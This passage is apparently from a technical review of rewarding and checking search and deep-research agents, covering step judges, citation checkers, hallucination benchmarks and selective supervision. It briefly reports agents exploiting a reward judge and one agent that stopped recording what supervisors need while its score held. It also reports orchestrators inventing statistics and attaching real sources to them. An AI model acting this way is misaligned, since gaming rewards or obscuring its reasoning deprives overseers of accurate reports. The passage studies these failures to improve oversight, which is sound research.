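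Zhou and colleagues report that their agent exploited the judge when they applied the judge's reward from the start of training. In that run, the judge passed 76.6% of the reasoning and exact match was 43.3%, compared with 69.7% and 44.7% when they introduced the reward gradually after the first pass through the data. This is fairly weak evidence of exploitation. More than half of the exact-match gap comes from a difference of seven answers on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions. A judge that works properly might also lower accuracy by discouraging lucky guesses. To show exploitation, the team would need an independent judge, or people, to find that the extra passages the judge passed were bad.

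Training on the judge's written feedback was a bigger failure. Kim and colleagues took 1,456 questions that their agent had got wrong, gave the judge's criticism to the original Qwen model and had it continue from the last good step. They rescored the new chains, applied the usual filter and retrained the agent on the enlarged set of pairs. Its average exact match on the five test sets fell from 34.5% to 23.8%, and it got worse on all of them, even though the training measures had improved, with the agent favouring the preferred step in 91% of pairs, up from 81%.

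The team thinks the agent failed because the new chains included discussion of the criticism, such as explanations of why an earlier step was wrong, and actions chosen to fit it. In normal use the agent gets no criticism, so it had learned to respond to something that wasn't there. The filter measured only answer quality, so it couldn't detect this. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it by removing the commentary and training again. Written feedback can still help, since Kwon and colleagues' checker raised accuracy by giving the agent feedback while it was answering.

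Most of these methods keep the final answer in the reward as a safeguard. *KnowGPO* does so to stop the agent from gathering information for its own sake. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026), which takes its step rewards from a graph of entities, uses the answer in the same way. *PiCA* (2026) warns that simply adding up step rewards can lead to reward hacking, so it applies a penalty that grows with each search from the third onwards. But a preset penalty on searches can also discourage an agent from checking whether two people with the same name are the same person.

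### The case for rewarding answers only

Answer rewards are much simpler. Jin and colleagues needed only questions, reference answers and a program to compare text. They avoided trained reward models because these require more computation and because language models are sensitive to the exact form of a reward in large-scale training. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained a search agent without labelled reasoning steps. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) argues for answer rewards on the grounds that good demonstrations of searching are hard to collect in large numbers.

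An agent trained on answers alone also has no step judge to exploit. It can still guess or rely on memory, but if g is close to zero, a lucky step rarely earns a reward, and rewarding only answers will mostly favour the same steps as judging each step. Step judges should help most on questions with a high g, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

Step-based methods are often credited with needing less data, usually based on the number of questions. PRO-Step started from 5,000 questions and, by its count, Search-R1 started from about 170,000. But PRO-Step also needed about 110,000 labelled steps, a trained judge and 64 rounds of exploration per question. A developer with plenty of questions and no good judge may find answer-based training cheaper.

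It is unclear whether step rewards still help bigger models, because all the agents that these teams trained in their main comparisons had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The TreePS-RAG team mostly used small and medium-sized models because it lacked the computing power for larger ones. The table shows the reported gain in average accuracy, in percentage points, over agents trained with answer rewards.

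| Method | Model with 3–4 billion parameters | Model with 7–8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| StepSearch | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| PRO-Step | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| TreePS-RAG, same training for both agents | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The first two rows suggest that the benefit of step rewards shrinks as models grow, perhaps because more capable models make fewer mistakes that these rewards could correct. But PRO-Step's smaller model also had the advantage of first learning from chains written by the larger one. The TreePS-RAG comparison, which has the best controls, shows no such trend. Results from two sizes of small model are a poor basis for predicting how much step rewards would help the leading models of late 2026, whose developers may also have much better step judges.

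There are also reasons to reward steps besides accuracy. Chu and colleagues' E-Closure trains an agent to give answers that follow from its chain, and a check on each step can miss answers that don't. If people supervise an agent by reading its chains, a small loss of accuracy might be acceptable in exchange for chains they can check. Developers who track only accuracy could miss a decline in what supervisors can check. In the experiment with the formatting reward, the score stayed almost the same while the agent stopped writing down much of what a supervisor would need.

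## Checking the reports of research agents

The rewards and scores described so far mostly depend on a short answer that a program can compare with a key. Research agents, often sold as "deep research", search the web for several minutes and then write a long report with citations. If two agents survey ways of removing alcohol from wine, both reports may be good even though they cover different methods and cite different studies. No answer key could list every acceptable report, and a reader given only one mark for the whole report wouldn't know which sentences to rely on.

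The same problem arises even when a good human version exists. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave systems the abstracts of 63 recent computer science papers and asked them to write each paper's related-work section. The published sections cited 23 works on average, but other sources could have replaced some of them. The team therefore used the human sections to judge whether a system had found the important facts and references, and checked its citations separately.

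For the second check, a program or model extracts the claims from the report, matches each claim to its cited sources, and tests whether those sources support it. This resembles step-level verification, but a report usually leaves out much of the reasoning behind it, so a bridging step may take up only half a sentence. For example, a report might state that Anna Berg, who designed the Halden Bridge, studied at Norvik University, citing Document A for the bridge and Document B for the university. The sentence assumes that both documents refer to the same woman, but the report never states this as a separate claim.

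### When neither source states the claim

DeepScholar-Bench applies two rules to such a sentence. One is citation precision, the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. Document A supports the claim about the bridge and Document B supports the claim about an Anna Berg at Norvik, so both citations count as precise. This rule catches citations unrelated to the sentence, but it does not test the bridging claim.

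Claim coverage is stricter. A sentence scores 1 if its cited sources support all its claims, and 0 otherwise. The judge considers the sources together, so a sound conclusion drawn from two documents can pass. It may also use sources cited in the sentence before or after, which helps when a writer gives the evidence in one sentence and the conclusion in the next. The Anna Berg sentence should fail, provided the judge detects its third claim.

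The two rules can produce very different scores for the same system. Patel and colleagues found that 40% of citations from the 2025 version of OpenAI's deep research model were precise, but only 14% of its sentences had full support. Bridging claims can't explain the whole gap, because a sentence with no citation nearby usually scores 0 on coverage and isn't counted in precision. A search agent built on Claude Opus 4 scored 70% on precision and 76% on coverage, and the team's own pipeline, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90% and 94%. All the systems could search only one preprint server, which is not how people normally use OpenAI's commercial product.

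Writers don't repeat a citation in every sentence, and a checker that looks only at cited sentences will miss many conclusions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, deal with this by tracing each uncited claim back to the earlier sentences it depends on. If C(s) is the set of sources cited in sentence s, and s depends on earlier sentences r₁, r₂ and so on, the checker uses

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

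In their example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of new solar cells and concludes in the next paragraph that solar farms will need less land. The conclusion has no citation, so it inherits the earlier citation. If a report described Berg's bridge and Berg's studies in separate sentences and then concluded that the bridge's designer had trained at Norvik, the conclusion would inherit the citations to Documents A and B.

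DEER can still miss a bridging claim. It first uses a model to sort claims into six types, then checks only three of them, skipping claims that the model classes as structural, internal to the report or otherwise impossible to verify. It could therefore skip a conclusion that looks like the writer's own analysis. In the set-up that Han and colleagues chose, the model separated claims to check from claims to skip with an F1 of 79. The checker also groups claims that share a web page, so it may not read both pages behind a bridging claim together.

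DEER also scores the quality of a report's analysis, using expert guidance on what a good report on the topic should contain. The judge for that score reads the report but not its sources, so it may catch a bad argument but not that the report has confused two women.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to representing the bridging step itself. A model turns each report into a graph that links premises to conclusions, including premises that support a conclusion only jointly. A judge then scores the report and compares it with others, and can request a check of any claim that might change its verdict. The checker is instructed, "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises", which is what the Anna Berg sentence requires. However, most claims never get this check, because the judge can make at most one request per report for each criterion. The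 checker also first reads the links in the claim's own paragraph and then runs a limited web search, so it may not see a source cited two paragraphs earlier.

In one of their cases, a report on removing alcohol from wine cited a study for the temperatures used in a machine called a spinning cone column. The study was actually about a different technology, GoLo, which runs under different conditions. The source was real and its topic matched, much as Document B does describe an Anna Berg. After the check, the report's score for evidence on that criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

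| Rule | Sources the checker uses | Sound claim joined from two sources | The Anna Berg sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScholar-Bench, citation precision | Each citation separately | Untested | Passes |
| DeepScholar-Bench, claim coverage | All citations in the sentence and its neighbours | Passes | Fails if the judge notices the identity claim |
| DEER | The sentence's citations and those it inherits | Passes if the checker selects it and reads both pages together | Fails under the same conditions |
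| CompareDR | Links in the paragraph, then a web search | Passes if the judge requests a check and the sources turn up | Fails if the judge requests a check |

### Scores for recent systems

DEER suggests that web search improves the evidence in a report more than the reasoning. With search, GPT-5.2's score for information integrity rose from 2.1 to 5.6 out of 10, but its score for analytical soundness fell from 6.2 to 6.1. Soundness also fell for the two other models tested with and without search, by 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.9 for Qwen3-235B. Han and colleagues think that a large amount of outside material can make the argument less clear.

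CompareDR tested systems from the autumn of 2026 on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| System | Evidence | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research, with GPT-6 | 86.1 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 83.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi Researcher, with Kimi K3 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 78.9 |
| Claude Research, with Claude Opus 5 | 69.6 | 52.0 | 66.9 |
| Gemini Deep Research, with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.1 | 35.5 | 51.2 |

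These scores partly depend on how each report compares with the others, so 86.1 doesn't mean that 86.1% of claims had support. Several members of the team also helped to build LongCat, which came second. The evaluator and a human reviewer agreed on which report was better overall in 69 of 80 pairs, but on which had better evidence in only 47. They still agreed overall in 69 pairs when the evaluator didn't have the results of the source checks. Preferences between whole reports seem to rarely depend on the errors that the checks find, so a high ranking is weak evidence that a report's claims are supported.

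Even a direct count of unsupported citations depends heavily on the checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five checkers judge the same cited answers, written by four open models. The strictest checker reported three to six times as many unsupported citations as the most lenient, with rates from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the checkers also judged 300 cited sentences. When one of them flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

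Goo and colleagues attribute much of the higher rate to false alarms, because the strictest checker accepted only 25% of supported claims on a test set with human labels. But a checker that rejected 75% of supported citations would have flagged about three quarters of the answers' citations, and this one flagged 18%. Its error rates on the test set evidently don't apply to these answers, so it is unclear which end of the range is nearer the truth. The checkers also compared each claim with one cited passage at a time, so a sound bridging claim with two citations could count as two unsupported citations.

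The team proposes setting the threshold with labelled examples instead of trusting a checker's own cutoff. Take n citations that people have marked as unsupported, sort them by the checker's score, and flag any new citation that scores no higher than number k on the list, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This should catch a fraction of at least 1 − α of unsupported citations. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, k is 90. The guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the labelled ones. When the examples paired claims with irrelevant passages from the same paper, a threshold set to catch 90% caught only 37% of errors in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. The Anna Berg sentence is this harder kind of error.

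### Checking the full trajectory

A check of the finished report can't show where an error began. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, introduced DeepHalluBench, which also checks an agent's plans, searches and notes. For commercial products the team rebuilt these from what each product's web page displays, which may omit some of the model's reasoning. They look for four types of failure:

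- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that nothing it retrieved supports (fabrication), or cites a source that doesn't support the claim (misattribution).
- **Noise:** it finds relevant evidence but neglects it in favour of less relevant material.
- **Intent:** it ignores a restriction in the question or plans a step that doesn't serve the question.
- **Propagation:** it plans a sensible-looking step that builds on an earlier error. Searching for Norvik's founding year after wrongly deciding that the bridge's designer studied there would be an example.

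The claim check has two rounds. In the first, the checker compares each claim in the report with the documents cited for it, and each claim in the notes with everything the agent has retrieved. Claims that fail go to the second round. For a cited claim in the report, the checker searches all the retrieved documents. If one of them supports the claim, the agent has misattributed it, and if none does, the agent has fabricated it. For a claim in the notes, the checker accepts it if it follows reasonably from earlier claims that passed.

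These rules can misjudge bridging claims. A claim passes the first round if at least one document supports it, so a sound conclusion in the report that needs two documents could fail both rounds and count as a fabrication. In the notes, the unsound claim about Anna Berg would probably pass, because the checker could treat it as a reasonable next step from two accepted claims about someone called Anna Berg.

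To test the checker, two annotators reviewed 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 units (actions and claims). Their agreement before discussion was high (a kappa of 0.83). In the first round they found discrepancies in 71% of units, and the team revised the checker's instructions. The rate was 46% in the second round and about 4% in the third. The team appears to have used the same trajectories each time, so the 4% may not apply to new ones. It also seems inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that the checker had reached the "clean" level, which allows at most five minor discrepancies per trajectory. Trajectories averaged about 440 units, so 4% would be nearly 18 discrepancies in each, though the two figures may count different things.

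Zhan and colleagues built the benchmark's 100 tasks by running two open agents on 322 candidate questions, keeping the 75 that led to the most errors, and adding 25 questions altered to have no answer. The results therefore show how agents perform on hard cases, not in ordinary use. The six agents are products and systems that their makers described in 2025.

| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Both together | Restrictions ignored | Actions built on earlier errors |
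|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six agents have almost the same share of bad claims, about 22%, and differ mainly in the kinds of errors they make. OpenAI's agent cited the wrong source less often than Perplexity's but fabricated more.

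Zhan and colleagues name the propagation of earlier errors as one of the main causes of failure, but the last column of the table gives little support for that. The audited trajectories averaged 155 actions and 286 claims. At the rates in the table, an agent in a trajectory of average length would take between zero and three actions based on earlier errors and make roughly 28 to 43 fabricated claims. One bad action can still ruin an answer if every later search depends on it, but the table doesn't show how often that happens.

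The paper's other evidence comes from linking errors that seem to follow from one another. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain fell in the first third of the trajectory. But the first error in any chain tends to come early. If errors were spread evenly across a trajectory and paired at random, the earlier one would fall in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). The links also rest largely on one claim implying another, which can happen without one error causing the other, as when an agent misreads the same page twice.

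The low figure counts only actions, so errors may still spread often. An agent can write a false claim in its notes and copy it into the report without planning any action around it.

### Which agent made the mistake

Many research agents are teams of agents. A planner may draft an outline. Searchers fetch and shorten pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report, sometimes from chapters that another agent has drafted. The agents can lose a citation or add a claim at each handover.

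*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) compares what each agent wrote with the inputs it received. For each sentence, GPT-5 mini collects all the supporting passages from the agent's inputs and tests whether together they support the sentence. If they don't, the agent has hallucinated. If they do, the agent may still have made one of three citation errors. It may have relied on input that had no citation, dropped the citations altogether, or kept only some of those it needed, for example by citing only Document A for a sentence that combines Documents A and B.

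This test suits bridging claims better than a check against one document at a time does. It may still be lenient, because its instructions count a sentence as fully supported if "most information" in it is supported, and the unsupported part could be the link between the two women.

The method traces an error in the final report back to its source. If the sentence containing the error doesn't match the orchestrator's inputs, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. If it does match, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied the supporting passage.

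The team applied this to three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. Nvidia's AI-Q uses a leading model as orchestrator and a small open model for research, MS-Agent uses GPT-5 models of different sizes, and TrajectoryKit uses the small gpt-oss-20b throughout. The figures come from up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 tasks.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
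| **Share of each agent's output with a mistake** | | | |
| Searcher copying excerpts from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher summarising | 62.0% (several pages) | 0.9% (one page) | 14.9% (one page) |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter writer | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| **Final report** | | | |
| Sentences needing a citation whose sources support them | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
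| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that are hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

Agents that combine several pages make many more mistakes than agents that work from one. This fits the idea that combining documents is the hard part, but the comparison isn't controlled. AI-Q's multi-page summaries come from a commercial search service, while the other systems' single-page summaries come from different models.

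A low support figure can reflect missing or poor citations rather than false claims. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator correctly stated Warren Buffett's 1992 view that Berkshire would keep most of its major holdings, but it left out the shareholder letter that the researcher had cited. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, since its orchestrator often invented precise statistics and attached real sources to them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality.

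AI-Q's researcher makes mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences but accounts for only 14.8% of the errors in the final report. If the orchestrator had used the researcher's notes without regard to their quality, that share would have been about 61%. The orchestrator errs on 30.9% of sentences, and 70.8% of the other 69.1%, or about 49% of all sentences, would have carried a researcher's mistake. One likely reason the actual share is lower is that the notes come with excerpts from the cited pages, which are far more reliable than the notes themselves, and the orchestrator can draw on those.

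The method also tends to understate earlier mistakes because it works backwards and stops at the first mismatch. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake. Fixing the orchestrator can expose these earlier errors. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

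Some errors pass from agent to agent. In one pattern, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator each repeated it faithfully. Such inherited errors made up about 15% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 47% in MS-Agent's and none in TrajectoryKit's. Propagation is therefore a larger problem than DeepHalluBench's count of actions suggests, at least in some systems, but many of the errors in these reports still arise in the last round of writing.

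Two simple changes to AI-Q had modest effects on a larger set of 50 tasks. Support for cited sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6% with the instruction about uncited information, and to 69.7% when the orchestrator received excerpts instead of notes. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be partly due to chance. The excerpts more clearly raised the share of relevant citations, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

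The blame figures are approximate. Graduate students classified 50 AI-Q sentences. Their final labels matched the method's in 76% of cases, and they agreed with it on the location of the supporting text in 75%. Nobody repeated this check for the other two systems.

### Correcting the experts

Researchers usually test claim checkers against human labels, but people find these reports hard to check too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to verify claims in AI reports on questions from their own fields. The team hid 143 claims with known answers among the others and planted an error in 120 of the 143, such as reversing cause and effect or merging two separate facts into a misleading claim.

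The experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). Calling every claim unsupported would have got 120 right. At most 23 of the experts' 56 mistakes were rejections of sound claims, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors. They had published in these fields and knew that there were hidden tests, so ignorance or indifference probably doesn't explain their mistakes, but verifying one such claim can take hours.

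Huang and colleagues then used the experts as auditors. An AI agent checked the same claims and submitted evidence whenever its verdict differed from the current label. The expert accepted the change only if the agent's case was stronger. In the first round, the agent was right on 104 claims, more than the experts. The experts adopted its verdict on 32 of the 40 claims that only the agent had judged correctly, and kept their own on 19 of the 23 that only they had. This raised the number of claims they labeled correctly to 115, more than either had reached alone. After two more rounds with stronger agents, it was 130 (90.9%).

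The audits can't help when the expert and the agent make the same mistake. In the first round this happened on 16 claims, and none of those labels improved. They could change only after a later agent disagreed with them.

DeepFact's agent checks claims against the wider literature, while the citation checks rely on the report's own sources. Huang and colleagues chose this approach partly because claims that combine several documents often have no citation, and partly because a cited source may be outdated or disputed. Of the test claims without planted errors, 27% were unsupported. The team chose important and risky claims to test, so the rate for whole reports may be lower.

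Four older fact-checking programs, which compare claims with short search excerpts, scored between 52.5% and 58.5% on the finished benchmark using GPT-4.1. Calling every claim supported would have scored about 59%. The team's checker, which reads whole reports and asks follow-up questions about each source, scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. It had an advantage because versions of it had proposed corrections to the labels in the last two rounds, although experts had to approve each correction.

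A checker can score high on DeepFact and still miss a missing link in a report's sources. If a biography on the web confirms that the two Anna Bergs are the same woman, DeepFact's checker should accept the sentence, even though Documents A and B don't support it.

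## Choosing which steps to check when supervising agents

An agent can take more steps than anyone has time to check. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent on 90 tasks. Its trajectories had up to 156 steps and averaged 8.2 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes trajectories with hundreds of steps, in which tracing errors by hand is too expensive. REVEAL's annotators took 5 to 10 minutes per step. At that pace, one person would need 17 to 33 hours to check 200 steps.

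A supervisor can check every step, a random sample, the steps most likely to be wrong, or the steps that the conclusion depends on. The chance of catching a bad step is

P(catch) = P(the bad step is among those checked) × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose one step in a 20-step chain is unsupported, and the judge misses 20% of the unsupported steps it checks. Five steps chosen at random include the unsupported one 25% of the time, so checking them catches it 20% of the time. If a ranking puts the unsupported step in the top five 70% of the time, checking those five catches it 56% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the judge also wrongly flags 5% of supported steps.

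| Steps checked | Bad step caught | Sound chains flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 80% | 64% |
| Five at random | 20% | 23% |
| The five ranked most likely to be wrong | 56% | 23% |
| The eight that the answer depends on, including the bad one | 80% | 34% |
| Five at random from those eight | 50% | 23% |

Random checks are no more efficient than checking everything, since both take 25 checks for each bad step caught, while the ranking takes about nine. Random checks are useful for measuring how often an agent makes mistakes. If the same judge flags 8.75% of randomly chosen steps, about 5% of all steps are unsupported. A few random checks also show what kinds of mistakes a ranking misses.

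### Ranking steps by risk

Wan and colleagues ranked the types of error agents make, using 555 errors that two annotators listed from failed trajectories. The most common were errors in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or searching too generally, followed by faulty reasoning. Their system, DeepVerifier, summarises a new trajectory, compares the summary with the list of known errors, and writes up to three questions about the weakest points, such as whether a source contains a particular claim. An agent with web access looks up the answers, and a judge accepts or rejects the original answer.

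The team tested it on 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Method | Wrong answers rejected, of 42 | Right answers rejected, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges without looking anything up | 6 | 0 |
| An agent with web access checks the answer as a whole | 20 | 3 |
| DeepVerifier, with up to three targeted questions | 30 | 10 |

The agent that checked the whole answer tended to redo the task from the beginning and often repeated the original mistake. DeepVerifier's targeted questions avoided some of those mistakes, so choosing what to check can improve detection as well as save money. But DeepVerifier also rejected ten right answers, and it gave 68 correct verdicts in total, only three more than the agent without targeted questions. The test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by late-2026 standards, and measured whether answers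 were right, not whether steps had support.

A ranking of steps to check may work better when it is specific to one agent. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) tested 18 legal agents and found that the types of hallucination clustered by agent framework, legal task and category. A supervisor could therefore use an agent's past mistakes to decide which of its steps to check.

Selective checks have also done well in programming. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a small model scores each action that a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. On 500 tasks, the open model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% without checks. It solved 75.3% at 3.35 times the cost when alternatives were compared at every step, and 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost when the small model compared them at only 3.4% of steps.

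Scores varied by about a point between runs, so the gain over no checks is uncertain, but the saving over comparisons at every step is large. However, the cost figures leave out the small model, which has to score every action. In an early test, comparing alternatives only when the agent was finishing its work did about as well as comparing them at every step. Comparisons at fixed intervals didn't bring the same benefit.

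### Narrowing the choice with a dependency graph

A dependency graph shows which earlier steps each step uses. For the Anna Berg chain it looks like this:

```
Berg designed the bridge (A) ────┐
                                 ├── designer studied at Norvik ──┐
A Berg studied at Norvik (B) ────┘                                ├── 1911
Norvik dates from 1911 (C) ───────────────────────────────────────┘
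```

Suppose the agent took another 12 steps that didn't contribute to the answer, such as reading about other bridges. The supervisor can skip these by working backwards from 1911. Someone with time for only one check should probably choose the bridging step, because Documents A and B contribute to the answer only through it. If an alumni register also linked the designer to Norvik, there would be a second route to the answer, and that check would be less urgent.

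The graph can mislead if it omits a dependency. Suppose the agent found a page about a second Anna Berg and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant. That step looks like a dead end, but the answer depends on the dismissal being right. A supervisor should also check steps where the agent ruled something out.

### Locating the step behind a wrong answer

Sometimes the supervisor already knows that the answer is wrong and wants to find the cause. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested 13 models on this task. They collected 693 trajectories from seven kinds of agent, of which 443 ended in a wrong answer. In each of those 443, human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that step 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. It found the step 64% of the time when the error was in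 reasoning, 45% when it was in retrieval and 15% when it was in using tools.

GPT-5 found 40.3% of the responsible steps in trajectories of up to five steps, but only 23.9% in those with eleven or more. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first error raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%. This method used 3.4 times as many tokens, and it did not make GPT-5 better at deciding whether a trajectory contained an error.

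These scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary failures. Liu and colleagues removed many easy cases by dropping every trajectory on which four model judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed. The task is also hard for people, who initially agreed on the step 78% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a dependency graph. It links each tool request to its result and asks a model which later steps use earlier content. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their inputs came from and what the steps affected, and picks the step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

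In one case an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings, and it answered five instead of six. The graph linked the table retrieved at step 12 to the comparison at step 16 and the answer at step 19, which narrowed the search for the error to those three steps. The table was right, but the agent left out *Demon Slayer*, tenth in one ranking, and included the film below it when it compared the rankings.

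The table shows results on 184 failed trajectories.

| Model | Exact step: one reading | Exact step: DeFA | Within three steps: one reading | Within three steps: DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 52.7% | 68.5% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.7% | 48.9% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.8% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

The graph roughly triples the chance of naming the exact step, but a supervisor who reads the seven steps around a model's first guess would do nearly as well without the graph. With one reading, the responsible step fell in that window 61% to 73% of the time, so the 0.7 in the worked example is plausible, at least when the supervisor knows that something went wrong. However, seven steps may be most of a short trajectory.

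On a second test set, made by inserting errors into trajectories, a judge that read each trajectory once already found the exact step with the error about 70% of the time, and DeFA found it 76% to 80% of the time. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones. *FALAT* (2026), which also searches along dependencies, attributes the weakness of a single reading partly to judges being sensitive to the order of the evidence.

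### Sending uncertain claims to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge checks every claim and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive judge. Do Rosario and Atef simulated one in October 2026, using the 495 claims on which they had tested GPT-6 Astra. The cheap judge was Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. Jev's verdict stood if it was confident enough, and otherwise GPT-6 Astra's verdict was used.

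| Set-up | Claims sent to GPT-6 Astra | Cost per 1,000 claims | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | none | $0.05 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| Cascade by confidence | 30% | $2.92 | 74.1% | 19.2% |
| Claims sent at random | 31% | $2.81 | 73.4% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | all | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |
| Perfect choice of claims | 20% | $1.60 | 82.9% | 12.1% |

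The cascade cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and had about the same balanced accuracy, but it passed more unsupported claims. Choosing claims by Jev's confidence worked no better than choosing at random, as far as a sample of this size can show. Jev's probability separated supported claims from unsupported ones better than it identified Jev's mistakes. The last row shows how much a better signal could achieve, but that result requires knowing in advance which claims Jev gets wrong.

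A supervisor who mainly wants to stop unsupported claims could instead send GPT-6 Astra every claim that Jev passes, and accept only those that both pass. Based on the published counts, this would let through 24 of the 198 unsupported claims (12.1%) and cost a little over $5 per thousand claims. It would also reject 31% of the supported claims, compared with 27% for GPT-6 Astra alone. The second judge helps much less than it would if the two made independent mistakes, in which case only six or seven unsupported claims would get past both.

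The researchers' company, which Do Rosario founded and runs, sells claim verification, so they have a commercial interest in cheap verification. They report receiving no discounts or other support from either judge's maker. They released their predictions and code, and reported the comparison with random selection even though it weakens the case for choosing claims by confidence.

At these prices, having GPT-6 Astra check 200 claims costs about $1.80, so cost is a poor reason to skip simple source steps. Checking a bridging step may cost more, because it may require several long documents, whereas the average request was only 843 tokens. Human time is far more expensive, so it matters which steps people review even when a model has checked them all.

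### What an agent must record

Checks like these depend on a usable record. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that verifying a claim should require only the agent's output, the cited sources and a structured record, and should take far less effort than producing the claim. Their record is a graph with three kinds of entry. Source entries hold an excerpt, its address and the time of retrieval. Reasoning entries hold an inference, its type and the model that made it. Claim entries hold a statement and its place in the report. Links between entries show whether one supports or contradicts another.

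The excerpt has to be exact. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an agent correctly judged that the literature supported a claim about how certain oxygen-containing molecules activate a protein when neurons die, but the sentence it cited was about the same molecules sensing the size of microbes. A reviewer who sees that sentence can reject the citation in seconds, while one who sees only the cited paper's title has to read the paper.

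Each claim also has to stay linked to its source as the agent works. Agents paraphrase evidence, shorten it to save memory and pass it to other agents. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that tracing claims reliably through long runs is still unsolved.

The agent must also mark its inferences. "The designer studied at Norvik" should appear as an inference from Documents A and B, or a reviewer may think Document B states it. The record should also include evidence the agent discarded. If the agent found a page about a second Anna Berg and dismissed it, a reviewer needs to see the page and the reason for dismissing it.

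An agent's own account of its work may be incomplete, so some systems keep a separate record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) records the agent's actions from outside and labels links between files as observed or inferred. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) copies the session transcript unchanged, then has a model group the entries and link claims to evidence. The copied entries are reliable, but the links are the model's interpretation and can be wrong. The paper demonstrates the system on two examples but does not measure whether it helps reviewers.

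Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how well a record supports checking.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete recorded path back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between retrieved sources that the agent reports |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim |

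The soundness measure tests each citation separately, so a sound bridging claim that needs two documents would fail on both citations. The proposed graph could solve this by testing each reasoning entry against all its inputs at once. Contradiction transparency covers only the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent could get a perfect score by never looking for contrary evidence. The proposal illustrates the measures with a constructed example and doesn't test them on a working agent.

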